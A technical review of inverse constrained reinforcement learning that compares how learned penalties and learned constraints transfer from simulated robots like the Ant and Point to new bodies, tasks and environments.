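Suppose the robot moves on a small grid and $\zeta$ has a separate value for each tile. If the learner steps on a tile ten times per run and the demonstrator never does, the second term lowers $\zeta$ for that tile, and the next policy avoids it. When the learner visits every tile as often as the demonstrator does, the two terms cancel and $\zeta$ stops changing.

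A network trained on limited data can easily forbid too much, so Anwar and colleagues added a regularising term that penalises the network in proportion to $1-\zeta(\tau)$ on both the demonstrations and the learner's own runs. This pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 unless the demonstrations give a reason to keep it low, so training favours explanations with few constraints.

They compared this method with two others. The first was a binary classifier, trained with the usual cross-entropy loss to tell the demonstrations from the learner's runs, whose output replaced $\zeta$ during constrained learning. The second was their version of GAIL, in which the learner has no constraint and maximises $r(s,a) + \log \zeta(s,a)$, where $\zeta$ is GAIL's discriminator. If the discriminator assigns zero probability to a step coming from the demonstrator, the penalty for that step is unlimited.

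The GAIL penalty did as well as ICRL on the robots that supplied the demonstrations. Both reached the demonstrator's level on the Ant and Half-Cheetah, and the plain classifier did much worse.

### A damaged Ant and a circling Point

To test transfer, Anwar and colleagues froze each learned $\zeta$ and trained new policies under it, with five random seeds per robot. The first new robot was an Ant with no motor torque on two of its legs. The task and the forbidden region stayed the same.

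The second was the Point, a simple robot that they rewarded for moving counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10. If $dx$ and $dy$ are the distances it moves in one step, the reward is

$$r = \frac{x\,dy - y\,dx}{1 + \big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 10\big|}.$$

($dx$ appears in both terms of the numerator in the paper, apparently by mistake. The version here matches the description in words.) The line $x=-3$ cuts off about 145 degrees, or 40%, of the circle, so the Point can't complete a lap without breaking the rule.

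With the ICRL constraint, both robots earned as much as an expert. With either of the other two constraints, the robots never entered the forbidden region but earned less than an agent trained to ignore the rule. Even that agent's reward was low, because Anwar and colleagues ended a run at the first violation when they measured reward, so the agent kept only what it had earned up to then.

### Why the other two methods forbade too much

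Anwar and colleagues infer from these scores that both rival methods constrained too many state-action pairs. They don't explain how this came about, but the small grid suggests one possible reason. If the demonstrator visits a tile $n_D$ times and the learner visits it $n_L$ times, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at

$$\zeta = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_L}.$$

When the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator, this equals one half on every tile they visit. Each step of acceptable behaviour then has a cost of one half, and no policy can keep the expected cost near zero. Under ICRL, the two terms of the gradient cancel at this point, and the regulariser can raise $\zeta$ towards 1.

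GAIL's discriminator also settles at one half when the learner matches the demonstrator. Using it as a penalty on the Ant then adds $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$ to the reward at every step. This constant doesn't change which policy is best if all runs have the same length.

The transfer test may have used the discriminator as a constraint instead of a penalty. Anwar and colleagues write that they transferred constraints by solving the constrained problem with the $\zeta$ they had already learned. If they did this for all three methods, the discriminator's values of one half became a cost that the new robots couldn't avoid. This would explain why the GAIL method equalled ICRL on the original Ant but failed on both new robots. The test would then have compared three ways of learning a constraint, and nobody would have tried the learned penalty as a penalty on a new robot.

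The discriminator might well have transferred badly as a penalty too. It gives a low score to anything the learner did that the demonstrator didn't, whether or not a rule forbids it. An Ant rewarded for distance has no reason to move in a circle, so the discriminator could penalise places the Point needs to visit.

In either case, the test shows little about how constraints compare with good learned rewards. Anwar and colleagues didn't test Fu and colleagues' state-only AIRL, which would have been a natural comparison for the damaged Ant, whose task hadn't changed. Nor did they test the Point with a position-only penalty added to the reward for circling, which would have been a fair comparison there. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, 2025) compares learned penalties and learned constraints more formally.

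### A second group repeats the test

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with ten seeds. The formula behind Anwar and colleagues' method is valid only in deterministic environments, so Baert and colleagues changed how it accounts for randomness to make it hold in stochastic ones too. They compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' original, GAIL and a variational method, which learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

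On the healthy Ant, Baert and colleagues' method performed about as well as the original method and the GAIL and variational methods. On both the Point and the damaged Ant, the original method's constraint did almost as well as theirs, while the GAIL and variational methods did far worse. So a different group of researchers, testing one more method, again found that methods with equal scores on the source robot can differ greatly in how well they transfer.

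The GAIL method failed in a different way this time. It produced no violations in the original test, but here it had many more violations and less reward than the two better methods, so a discriminator can forbid too much in one implementation and too little in another. The journal version (Baert et al., 2025) suggests that similar violations in a gridworld may occur because the discriminator doesn't recognise forbidden steps that it didn't see during training.

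Violation counts can be uninformative on the source robot too. Baert and colleagues tested their method on the healthy Ant with four weights on the bonus for randomness. None produced a violation, but the average reward ranged from 5,985 to 7,338.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022 between the two transfer experiments, also found different rankings on the source robots. It used the same forbidden region for the Ant and Half-Cheetah as the original experiments. The table gives the average reward collected before any violation and the share of runs with a violation.

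| Method | Ant, reward | Ant, violations | Half-Cheetah, reward | Half-Cheetah, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL penalty | 7,210 | 0% | 3,480 | 0% |
| Plain binary classifier | 12,000 | 0% | 870 | 47% |
| Anwar and colleagues' ICRL | 8,550 | 0% | 3,020 | 40% |
| Variational ICRL | 13,700 | 2% | 3,810 | 0% |

The plain classifier, which did worst in the original experiments, got a higher reward than Anwar and colleagues' method on the Ant. Their method also violated the constraint in 40% of runs on Half-Cheetah, where they had reported expert-level performance. These differences suggest that the results depend heavily on implementation and tuning, so a transfer result from five seeds calls for caution. The variational method had the highest reward on the benchmark's Ant, but its constraint was one of the two that transferred badly in Baert and colleagues' experiment.

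### The inputs and the source task

The constraint for the Point came from a repeat of the source experiments in which the network's only inputs were the $x$ and $y$ coordinates, so it differed slightly from the one that had worked on the Ant.

Limiting the network's input to $x$ and $y$ made the problem much easier. The true rule depends on $x$ alone, so these coordinates are enough to express it, and the network could no longer learn a rule that depended on the Ant's gait or the angle of a leg. But the experimenters had to know that position was enough. If the rule had been to keep the torso level, the network couldn't have learned it from $x$ and $y$, and the Point might have had no comparable measurement. For the constraint to transfer, the coordinates also had to mean the same thing for both robots, and the forbidden region had to stay in the same place.

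Sharing the right inputs wasn't enough, however. Anwar and colleagues describe the restriction as applying to all the source experiments, including those with the two rival methods, yet both methods still forbade too much.

The damaged Ant needed no such choice because it has the same measurements as the healthy one. It was a harder test in one respect, since a healthy demonstrator never drags two limp legs, and a network that reads the whole posture could have classed that posture as forbidden. The ICRL network evidently didn't do this enough to lower the reward. Because the task and the forbidden region also stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence in the paper that a learned constraint can still work after a change of body.

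The Point also had a new task, and in its case the position of the forbidden region mattered. ICRL lowers $\zeta$ where the learner goes and the demonstrator doesn't, so it can learn a rule only if the learner would otherwise break it in the source task. Anwar and colleagues placed the region behind the Ant because an unconstrained Ant tends to walk backwards. If they had placed it where the Ant rarely goes, the demonstrations would have looked much the same with or without the rule, and the network would have had little evidence of it. The Point, which travels in every direction as it circles, could then have entered the forbidden region.

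## Learned penalty against learned constraint

The Ant experiments left open how a learned constraint compares with a learned penalty that the new robot adds to its own task reward. Two later papers disagree about this. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL can learn whatever ICRL learns, and that nothing is lost in transfer. Yue and colleagues reply that a penalty takes fewer samples to learn but may not keep the robot safe in a new environment. Both papers give both learners the true task reward, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

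### Merging the multiplier and the cost

ICRL algorithms usually handle a constraint by putting a price on it. The learner maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost function and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. If the policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm raises $\lambda$. If the policy stays well within the budget, the algorithm lowers it. Learning a constraint therefore involves three nested searches, for a cost function, a multiplier and a policy:

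$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\big].$$

$J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The bracket measures how far the demonstrator outscores the learner. The policy search minimizes this gap, and the other two searches maximize it. The demonstrator's own cost takes the place of a budget.

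Hugessen and colleagues noticed that $c$ and $\lambda$ appear only as a product. If the set of candidate cost functions contains every positive multiple of each of its members, any pair $(c, \lambda)$ can be replaced by the single function $\lambda c$, with a multiplier of 1, without changing the gap. Conversely, any single function $c$ is the same as the pair $(c, 1)$. Searching over $c$ alone therefore gives the same optimal value as searching over both $c$ and $\lambda$, so the problem reduces to ordinary IRL with a known reward and a learned penalty.

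The network that Anwar and colleagues used doesn't meet the condition on scaling, because its costs lie between 0 and 1 and so it can't double a cost of 0.8. Hugessen and colleagues replaced its output with one that has no upper limit. They also added a term to the training loss that pushes the cost of demonstrated steps towards zero, since the demonstrator is supposed to be safe.

### What the benchmarks measured

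Hugessen and colleagues tested the simplified method on the five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The robots are Ant, Half-Cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum, and most of the constraints limit the robot's position along one axis. They trained each method for five million steps with five random seeds. They measured the share of runs with a violation, and the reward collected before the first violation divided by the demonstrator's reward.

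They chart the scores and summarise each across robots with four statistics, including the mean and the median. A basic version of the penalty learner generally collected more reward than Anwar and colleagues' method, but the difference was not always statistically significant. It had significantly fewer violations on three of the four statistics. The full version also estimates future reward and future penalty separately and periodically resets part of the network. It collected significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement over the basic version came from the extra term in the loss.

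Averages over five robots hide some variation. On three robots, at least one version of the penalty learner clearly collected more reward than Anwar and colleagues' method at a comparable violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped.

They also trained on sets of Half-Cheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the rule. The older GAIL penalty collected no reward before its first violation. The new penalty learner and Anwar and colleagues' method both kept violations near zero. Of the two, the new learner collected more reward on average, but the difference was significant only with 20% bad demonstrations.

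This is good evidence that a learner can do without the multiplier, but it doesn't show that dropping the multiplier caused the gains, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Anwar and colleagues' method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues tried it with their own choice of algorithm, and they acknowledge that they can't call IRL better in all cases. A more practical advantage of their method is that they tuned only the penalty's learning rate for each robot, and tried only two values.

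None of these experiments tested transfer. Hugessen and colleagues instead argue that the learned penalty equals a learned cost multiplied by a positive factor, so a user can treat the penalty as a cost function in a new environment and let the algorithm find a new multiplier. They conclude that there is "no loss in the transferability".

In a follow-up post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the method trained a policy to keep a small robot car in the right-hand lane of a simulated loop, and the policy then made a few successful turns around a real loop. But this test transferred the policy and not the penalty, so it doesn't settle the question either.

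That work's simulations illustrate how hard it is to weigh a rule against a task by hand. A policy trained on a human-designed reward stayed in its lane but made little progress, while one rewarded only for speed drove well but often left the lane. On the larger loop, adding the learned penalty to the speed reward nearly doubled the time spent in the correct lane.

### A shortcut that doubles in value

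Yue and colleagues accept any reward correction that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, and any cost function under which that policy earns the most reward of any policy within the budget.

Suppose a forbidden shortcut gives a robot a reward of 10 and the safe route gives 4. A penalty of 7 reduces the shortcut's reward to 3, so the robot takes the safe route. In a new environment, the shortcut gives 20 and the safe route still gives 4. The same penalty reduces the shortcut's reward to 13, so the robot takes the shortcut.

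If the robot instead uses the same 7 as a cost with a budget of zero, every trip through the shortcut exceeds the budget, no matter how much reward the trip earns. In practice, the algorithm enforces the budget by raising the multiplier.

| What the robot carries over | Shortcut pays 10 | Shortcut pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 7 | 3 against 4: safe route | 13 against 4: shortcut |
| Penalty of 1,000 | −990 against 4: safe route | −980 against 4: safe route |
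| Cost of 7, budget of zero | Safe route once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.86 | Safe route once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.29 |

A multiplier of 2.29 raises the effective penalty from 7 to 16, which equals the difference between the two routes in the new environment. The constraint learner succeeds because it can adjust its penalty, while the penalty learner's stays at 7.

So the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Yue and colleagues show what can happen if the robot keeps a penalty's size fixed. Hugessen and colleagues propose keeping the penalties' locations and relative sizes but finding their overall size again.

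The proposal is sound for simple penalties. Suppose a penalty is never a bonus, is zero everywhere the demonstrator goes, and makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. The corresponding constraint permits only policies that incur no penalty, so each permitted policy's corrected reward equals its task reward. The demonstrator's policy is permitted and no policy has a higher corrected reward, so no permitted policy can earn more task reward. It is therefore optimal under the constraint too. The argument doesn't cover every correction that Yue and colleagues allow, because their definition also permits bonuses.

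Using a learned penalty as a constraint can magnify small errors. Suppose the network puts a penalty of 0.01 on a harmless tile. A robot trained with the penalty will still cross the tile whenever that saves a little time, but a constraint with a budget of zero would forbid it from crossing at all. Hugessen and colleagues push costs towards zero only on steps that the demonstrator took, so small errors elsewhere are quite possible. A user could ignore costs below some threshold or allow a small budget, but would need a way to choose the threshold or budget.

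Finding a new multiplier also requires training in the target environment. The algorithm can detect that the multiplier is too low only after the robot takes the shortcut, which is harmless in a simulator but may cause harm on a road.

### The price of learning a cost function

Yue and colleagues' first theoretical result favours the penalty. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can ask a simulator what any action would lead to and what the demonstrator would do in any state. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a desired accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is at most of the order of

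$$\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ for the penalty,}\qquad \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\;\text{ for the cost function.}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The bound for the cost function is worse by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

The cost learner uses the additional samples to estimate how much reward each action would have earned compared with the demonstrator's choice. It needs these estimates to identify forbidden shortcuts. A penalty learner only needs to make the demonstrator's choice score highest.

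The factor of 100 leaves out $\sigma$, which grows when some forbidden action is only slightly better than the demonstrator's, or some allowed action is only slightly worse. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step and the smallest such difference is 0.1, the cost learner's bound is about 93,000 times larger at $\gamma = 0.9$. Both bounds are upper limits on the data each learner might need, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning a cost function always takes more data. In the gridworld experiments, however, the penalty learner converged faster.

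### What the theorems guarantee in a new environment

The main safety guarantee for the cost function, Lemma 5.2, applies to hard constraints. It covers actions that, in both environments, are forbidden but would earn more than the demonstrator's policy if allowed. Yue and colleagues assume that at least one such action exists. If the learner has estimated the cost function accurately enough, every such action has a positive cost, so a robot with a budget of zero can't take any of them in the target environment.

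As with the Ant, the guarantee doesn't cover a forbidden action that was unattractive in the source, because the demonstrations contain no evidence of a rule against it.

The guarantee also applies to particular actions in particular states. If the learner assigns the cost to stepping up from one tile, rather than to standing on the tile above, the cost won't deter the robot from reaching the upper tile by another route.

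Theorem 5.3 describes when a penalty fails. In the source environment, the demonstrator's action is worth more than the forbidden one by some margin, after the penalty is applied. The robot will choose the forbidden action if the new environment raises its value relative to the demonstrator's action by more than this margin and also makes it better than every other action. The increase can come from new rewards, new dynamics or the different policy the robot follows afterwards. This is essentially the arithmetic of the shortcut, extended to decisions with long-term consequences. The theorem doesn't establish how often such a change occurs in practice.

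Yue and colleagues check it on a grid of two columns and five rows, with $\gamma = 0.7$. The robot starts at the bottom left and gets a reward of 10 at the top left, and a forbidden tile lies on the direct path. They choose a penalty of 3 for that tile. From the tile below it, going up has a value of 1.9 and going right has a value of 2.4, so the robot goes around. In the target environment, the goal reward is 20 and four tiles have 30% randomness. Going up now has a value of 6.8 and going right only about 4.0, so the robot enters the forbidden tile.

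In the source, any penalty above 2.5 would have kept the robot off the tile. In the target, going up is worth 9.8 before the penalty, so on these figures the penalty would have had to exceed about 5.8. Like Liu and colleagues' two-path example, this example uses a penalty close to the smallest that explains the demonstrations.

A constraint can ensure safety by forbidding too much, so Theorem 5.7 addresses how much reward the robot gives up. It assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments, that the robot's objective includes a bonus for randomness, and that every policy visits every allowed state with at least a minimum frequency. Under these conditions, the loss stays small if the learned cost function works well with the new reward under the old dynamics and either the cost function is accurate or the dynamics are similar. The theorem measures the similarity of the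 dynamics with the same principal angles that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used for rewards.

The guarantee is weak in practice because one of its constants shrinks exponentially as the robot looks further ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and a randomness bonus of weight 1, this constant contains the factor $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths. The bound divides by this constant, so even a very small initial loss could make the guarantee useless. Yue and colleagues also leave penalties out of this analysis, arguing that safety comes first, so the theorem doesn't compare the two methods.

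### Would a very large penalty work?

One objection is that the penalty could be larger than 7. A penalty of 1,000 deters the shortcut until its reward exceeds 1,004. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that under suitable conditions some finite penalty always enforces safety, and that making it larger doesn't harm optimality. They add that it is often impossible to compute the smallest sufficient penalty.

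A designer doesn't need the smallest one, however. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a robot that stays in an unsafe state forever once it enters one, and receives $-C$ at every step there. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, the robot earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever. If it stays safe, it earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that safety wins whenever

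$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, a penalty of 1.9 per step is enough. If rewards in the new task can reach 15 per step, the penalty has to be about 28. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that the required penalty also depends on the size of the environment and on how much control the agent has over what happens. A designer who can bound all these quantities in advance can choose a penalty that will still be large enough in the new task.

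So the objection is correct for hard constraints when the designer knows which states are forbidden. But a learner has to infer them, and multiplying a learned penalty by 1,000 also multiplies its errors. The harmless tile's penalty rises from 0.01 to 10, and the robot will avoid it almost as strictly as if it were forbidden. A very large learned penalty therefore behaves much like a constraint with no budget, and can be too conservative for the same reason.

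Varied demonstrations would help the penalty learner differently, by raising the minimum penalty consistent with the demonstrations. If a second demonstrator refuses the shortcut when it yields a reward of 20, the penalty must be at least 16 instead of 6. Villin and colleagues choose where to request demonstrations based on how uncertain the reward still is. A similar method could look for environments where breaking the suspected rule would yield an especially high reward.

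Large penalties don't work for soft constraints. Suppose the demonstrator is allowed to take the shortcut in up to one run out of twenty and uses the whole allowance. Without a bonus for randomness, a demonstrator who sometimes takes each route must find them equally good, so the penalty has to be exactly 6. When the shortcut's reward is 20, the penalty has to be exactly 16. No single penalty fits both task rewards, which matters more when demonstrators pursue several tasks.

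The penalty of 6 can still work as a cost in both environments if the user also transfers a budget of $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$. The user can't tell from the learned function alone how often the robot may take the shortcut. When the constraint is soft, Hugessen and colleagues' proposal therefore requires both the penalty and the demonstrator's average cost.

### The transfer experiments

Yue and colleagues tested both methods in four 7×7 gridworlds. The robot could move in eight directions and had to reach a goal without entering forbidden tiles. In the source environments, the reward for reaching the goal was 1, and the robot moved at random 5% of the time. In the target environments, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the robot moved at random 10% of the time. The discount factor was 0.7, and each experiment used three random seeds.

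Both methods learned to avoid the forbidden tiles in the source environments, and the penalty learner did so faster. In all four target environments, the transferred penalties led to policies with costs above zero. With the transferred cost functions, costs fell to zero and rewards approached those of an expert in the target environment. The paper reports these results as learning curves.

These results agree with the theory, but the change in reward was easy to correct for. The goal was the only source of task reward, so raising its value from 1 to 15 multiplied every policy's reward by 15. This doesn't change which policy is best under a constraint, but it makes a fixed penalty one-fifteenth as important. Since both methods receive the new task reward, the penalty learner could have multiplied its penalty by 15 too, which would have restored the original balance and left only the extra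 randomness to deal with.

The experiment still shows a weakness of fixed penalties, since a new task reward is rarely just a multiple of the old one and the right adjustment to the penalty may not be obvious. But it would have been more informative with a rescaled penalty, a very large one, and a learned penalty used as a constraint in the way Hugessen and colleagues suggest. The last would have tested their transfer claim directly.

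An appendix varies the reward more gradually in the first gridworld, under a soft constraint with a budget of 0.015. The learned penalty remained safe when the reward for reaching the goal was 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but became unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The learned cost function was safe at all six values. The penalty therefore tolerated a 40% increase in the reward but not a 60% increase, which is the paper's clearest measurement of how far the reward could rise before the penalty failed.

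A learned cost function can also fail under a soft constraint if the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the true cost of a tile is 1, the learned cost is 0.85 and the budget is 0.8. (These figures omit a discount that affects all three equally.) In the source, a path through the tile exceeds the budget under either cost, so training doesn't correct the estimate. In the target, the robot slips onto another tile 10% of the time when it tries to enter. This lowers the expected learned cost to 0.765, which is within the budget, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which still exceeds it. The robot therefore takes a path that the true constraint forbids.

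Their last experiment used Half-Cheetah, which had to stay out of the region behind $x = -3$. The target multiplied the task reward by 1.1 and added random noise to every observation. Again the learned penalty failed to prevent violations, while the learned cost function transferred better. The 10% increase in reward seems unlikely to explain this by itself, since the gridworld penalty still worked after a 40% increase. The noise may have mattered more, because it alters the inputs to the learned function, but the experiment changed both at once and used only three seeds.

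### Penalties as a head start

In an earlier experiment, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) found that penalties did help in new environments. Its method, MESC-IRL, subtracts a learned penalty from a known task reward. The paper calls this a soft constraint, but it sets no limit on violations, so the robot may break a rule whenever the benefit exceeds the penalty.

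Each grid had nine by nine tiles, some of them blue or green. The robot lost 4 points for each step, or about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. It lost another 50 for entering a constrained tile, taking a constrained action or encountering a constrained colour. Actions failed 10% of the time and sent the robot in a random direction. The penalty was a weighted sum of 92 features: 81 for the tiles, eight for the actions and three for the colours (blue, green and none).

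To test transfer, Glazier and colleagues first used MESC-IRL to learn penalties from 50 demonstrations in one grid. They then generated another grid with a new start, goal, colour arrangement and set of constrained tiles, and trained the method twice on 50 new demonstrations, once starting from the old penalties and once from scratch. Over 50 such grids, starting from the old penalties gave faster learning, higher average reward and behaviour closer to the new demonstrations.

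This could work because the features included colours and actions, and penalties on those still applied in the new layout. The method could also use the new demonstrations to correct outdated penalties on particular tiles.

The experiment therefore shows that old penalties can be a useful starting point, but it does not show that they would keep a robot safe without further demonstrations. The version with transfer had 100 demonstrations in total and the version without it had 50, so the higher reward with transfer may come partly from the additional data.

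The test also favoured penalties because the demonstrators were weighing a penalty of 50 against their task reward, and both the penalty and the scale of the task reward stayed the same in the new grids. If a rule is a preference with a fixed weight against the task reward, then a penalty is the right thing to learn, and a constraint with a zero budget would stop the robot from making trade-offs that the demonstrator would accept. In Yue and colleagues' gridworlds, no amount of task reward justified breaking the rule, and the scale of the task reward changed.

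## One constraint shared by several tasks

In most experiments so far, the learner inferred a constraint from one task and applied it to another. Demonstrations of a single task are a poor source for such a constraint because they don't show what is acceptable in much of the environment. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A person who only makes sandwiches shows the robot very little about which ways of handling plates are acceptable.

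### What one task leaves undecided

Suppose an office floor has three rows of three tiles. A robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right, and the tile between them is wet. The demonstrator goes up to the middle row, along it and back down. This takes four steps, whereas crossing the wet tile would take two.

The demonstrator never visits the wet tile or the three tiles in the top row. A constraint that forbids all four fits the demonstrations perfectly, but only crossing the wet tile would have saved time. Going through the top row takes six steps, so the demonstrator would have stayed out of it whether or not it was allowed.

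In a second task, the robot starts in the same corner and has to reach the top middle tile. The first constraint makes this impossible because it forbids that tile. The demonstrator walks up the left side and turns right at the top, which shows that two of the three top tiles are safe.

| Tile | Forbidden after the first errand | Forbidden after both errands | Truly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle (wet) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
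| Top left and top middle | Yes | No | No |
| Top right | Yes | Yes | No |
| The other five | No | No | No |

The top right tile remains forbidden by mistake until some errand leads there.

An algorithm given the task reward should in principle be able to detect that entering the top row would not have earned the demonstrator more reward. Kim and colleagues explain why it may forbid the row anyway. Learners usually get a bonus for randomness, so they occasionally visit every tile they can reach. The algorithm compares where the learner and the demonstrator go, and it can always separate the two a little better by forbidding another tile that only the learner visited. Anwar and colleagues' regulariser counteracts this by favouring fewer constraints, but it can't show that a particular tile is safe, as a demonstration that crosses the tile can.

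### A game with one constraint and many policies

Kim and colleagues describe constraint learning as a game between two optimisers, the policy player and the constraint player, which alternate for a number of rounds. The policy player searches for the policy that earns the most task reward while incurring no more cost than the demonstrator. The constraint player then searches for a cost function that maximises the extra cost of the policies found so far, relative to the demonstrator. With one task, this is the objective that Hugessen and colleagues later simplified.

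For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints from these rounds produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. Over a run of $T$ steps, this policy's true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, which is how much better it would have done per step with the best fixed cost function in hindsight. This regret shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

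Each policy satisfies the current constraint as well as the demonstrator does, so the constraint player never scores above zero. If the policies violated the true constraint much more than the demonstrator did, that constraint would have scored well above zero, and the constraint player would have had large regret. This argument requires the true constraint to be among the candidates.

But a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do also satisfies this guarantee. The policy can copy the demonstrator, which is safe and earns the same reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show how the constraint would work on another task.

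For $K$ tasks with known rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, Kim and colleagues add up the objectives:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\, r_k-\lambda_k c)-J(\pi_k,\, r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big].$$

As before, $J$ is an expected total, and $\pi_E^k$ is the demonstrator's policy for task $k$. Each task has its own policy $\pi_k$ and multiplier $\lambda_k$, but all tasks share the cost function $c$. The constraint player can choose only cost functions that keep every demonstrator within a budget of zero. In the small office, it can't put a cost on the top middle tile once a demonstrator has walked there.

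### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give two answers. The first is a set of conditions under which the demonstrations determine the cost function completely, apart from its scale. There must be as many different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 400 in a grid with 100 tiles and four actions. Each demonstrator must be optimal and must earn less reward because of the constraint. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong.

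The second answer assumes that old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. If the constraint is learned from enough tasks, a policy trained under it does nearly as well as the demonstrator on a new task, in both reward and true cost. This holds on average over tasks, so it doesn't rule out a serious violation on a particular one.

If a constraint forbids what the demonstrator does on more than one task in ten, the chance that demonstrations on $K$ random tasks fail to rule it out is at most $0.9^K$. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 94 tasks are enough to bring the chance that at least one such constraint remains below 5%. If the learner may forbid any combination of 100 tiles, there are $2^{100}$ candidates, and the same calculation gives almost 700 tasks. These figures allow for the worst case, and a method that favours simple constraints may need far fewer. After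 only ten tasks, the chance that a given constraint of this kind remains could be as high as 35%.

### From a straight boundary to a maze

The single-task experiments used a simulated Ant rewarded for moving in the positive $x$ direction. In one experiment its speed had to stay below 0.75, and in the other its position had to satisfy $0.5x - y \le 0$. The learner received 20 demonstrations and looked for a linear function of speed or position.

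Kim and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay, which estimates the constraint once instead of over several rounds. The earlier method's way of sampling alternative trajectories isn't practical for runs of 1,000 steps, so they had to replace it. The table gives averages over three seeds, with reward and true cost measured relative to the demonstrator.

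| Constraint and method | Error in the constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, after 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position, earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed, after 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed, after 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed, earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, the method had recovered both constraints almost exactly and earned more reward than the demonstrator, though with slightly more speeding. It also earned more than demonstrators whose actions included random noise, and was about as safe.

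One task was enough here, mainly because Kim and colleagues had limited the constraint to a linear function of position. Such a function can only divide the floor along a straight line, so it can't produce the worst kind of over-conservative constraint, which forbids each unvisited spot separately.

The multi-task experiment used an Ant in a maze and represented the constraint with a neural network. The Ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The ten tasks had goals in different cells of the rightmost column, and each could start from either of two places on the left. The learner was given demonstrations of all ten tasks and never interacted with the real maze. A planner chose a route over a 10 × 10 grid, and separately trained controllers moved the Ant from cell to cell.

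The network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The network trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze, and its policies matched the demonstrators in reward and constraint violations.

Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs by taking either the average or the maximum, but neither worked. The small office example suggests why. If only one task leads through a cell, the other nine networks are trained without any demonstration that the cell is safe, and several may forbid it. The maximum forbids the cell if any network does, and the average can forbid it if enough of them do. Pooling the demonstrations before training avoids this.

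The maze experiment is good evidence that a constraint learned from one task can be useless for others, and that pooling data across tasks can fix this. But the network had seen demonstrations of all ten tasks, so the experiment didn't test transfer to new ones. Training on seven goals and testing on the other three would have shown whether the map was accurate enough in areas the demonstrations didn't cover. All ten tasks also shared the same dynamics, and pooling them doesn't remove the dependence on the demonstrator's dynamics that *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes.

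### Later attempts to fill the gaps

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' method. It uses the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a safety filter on the labels. The filter changes a controller's commands only when they would take the robot out of the safe set.

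The learner has a reference controller instead of a task reward. This controller does the task without regard for safety, and the learner attributes the demonstrator's departures from it to the constraint. If the demonstrator departs from it for another reason, such as personal preference, the learner may forbid safe states. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the constraint then becomes conservative. They describe in a remark how to use several tasks, each with its own reference controller, but each of their four simulated systems has only one task.

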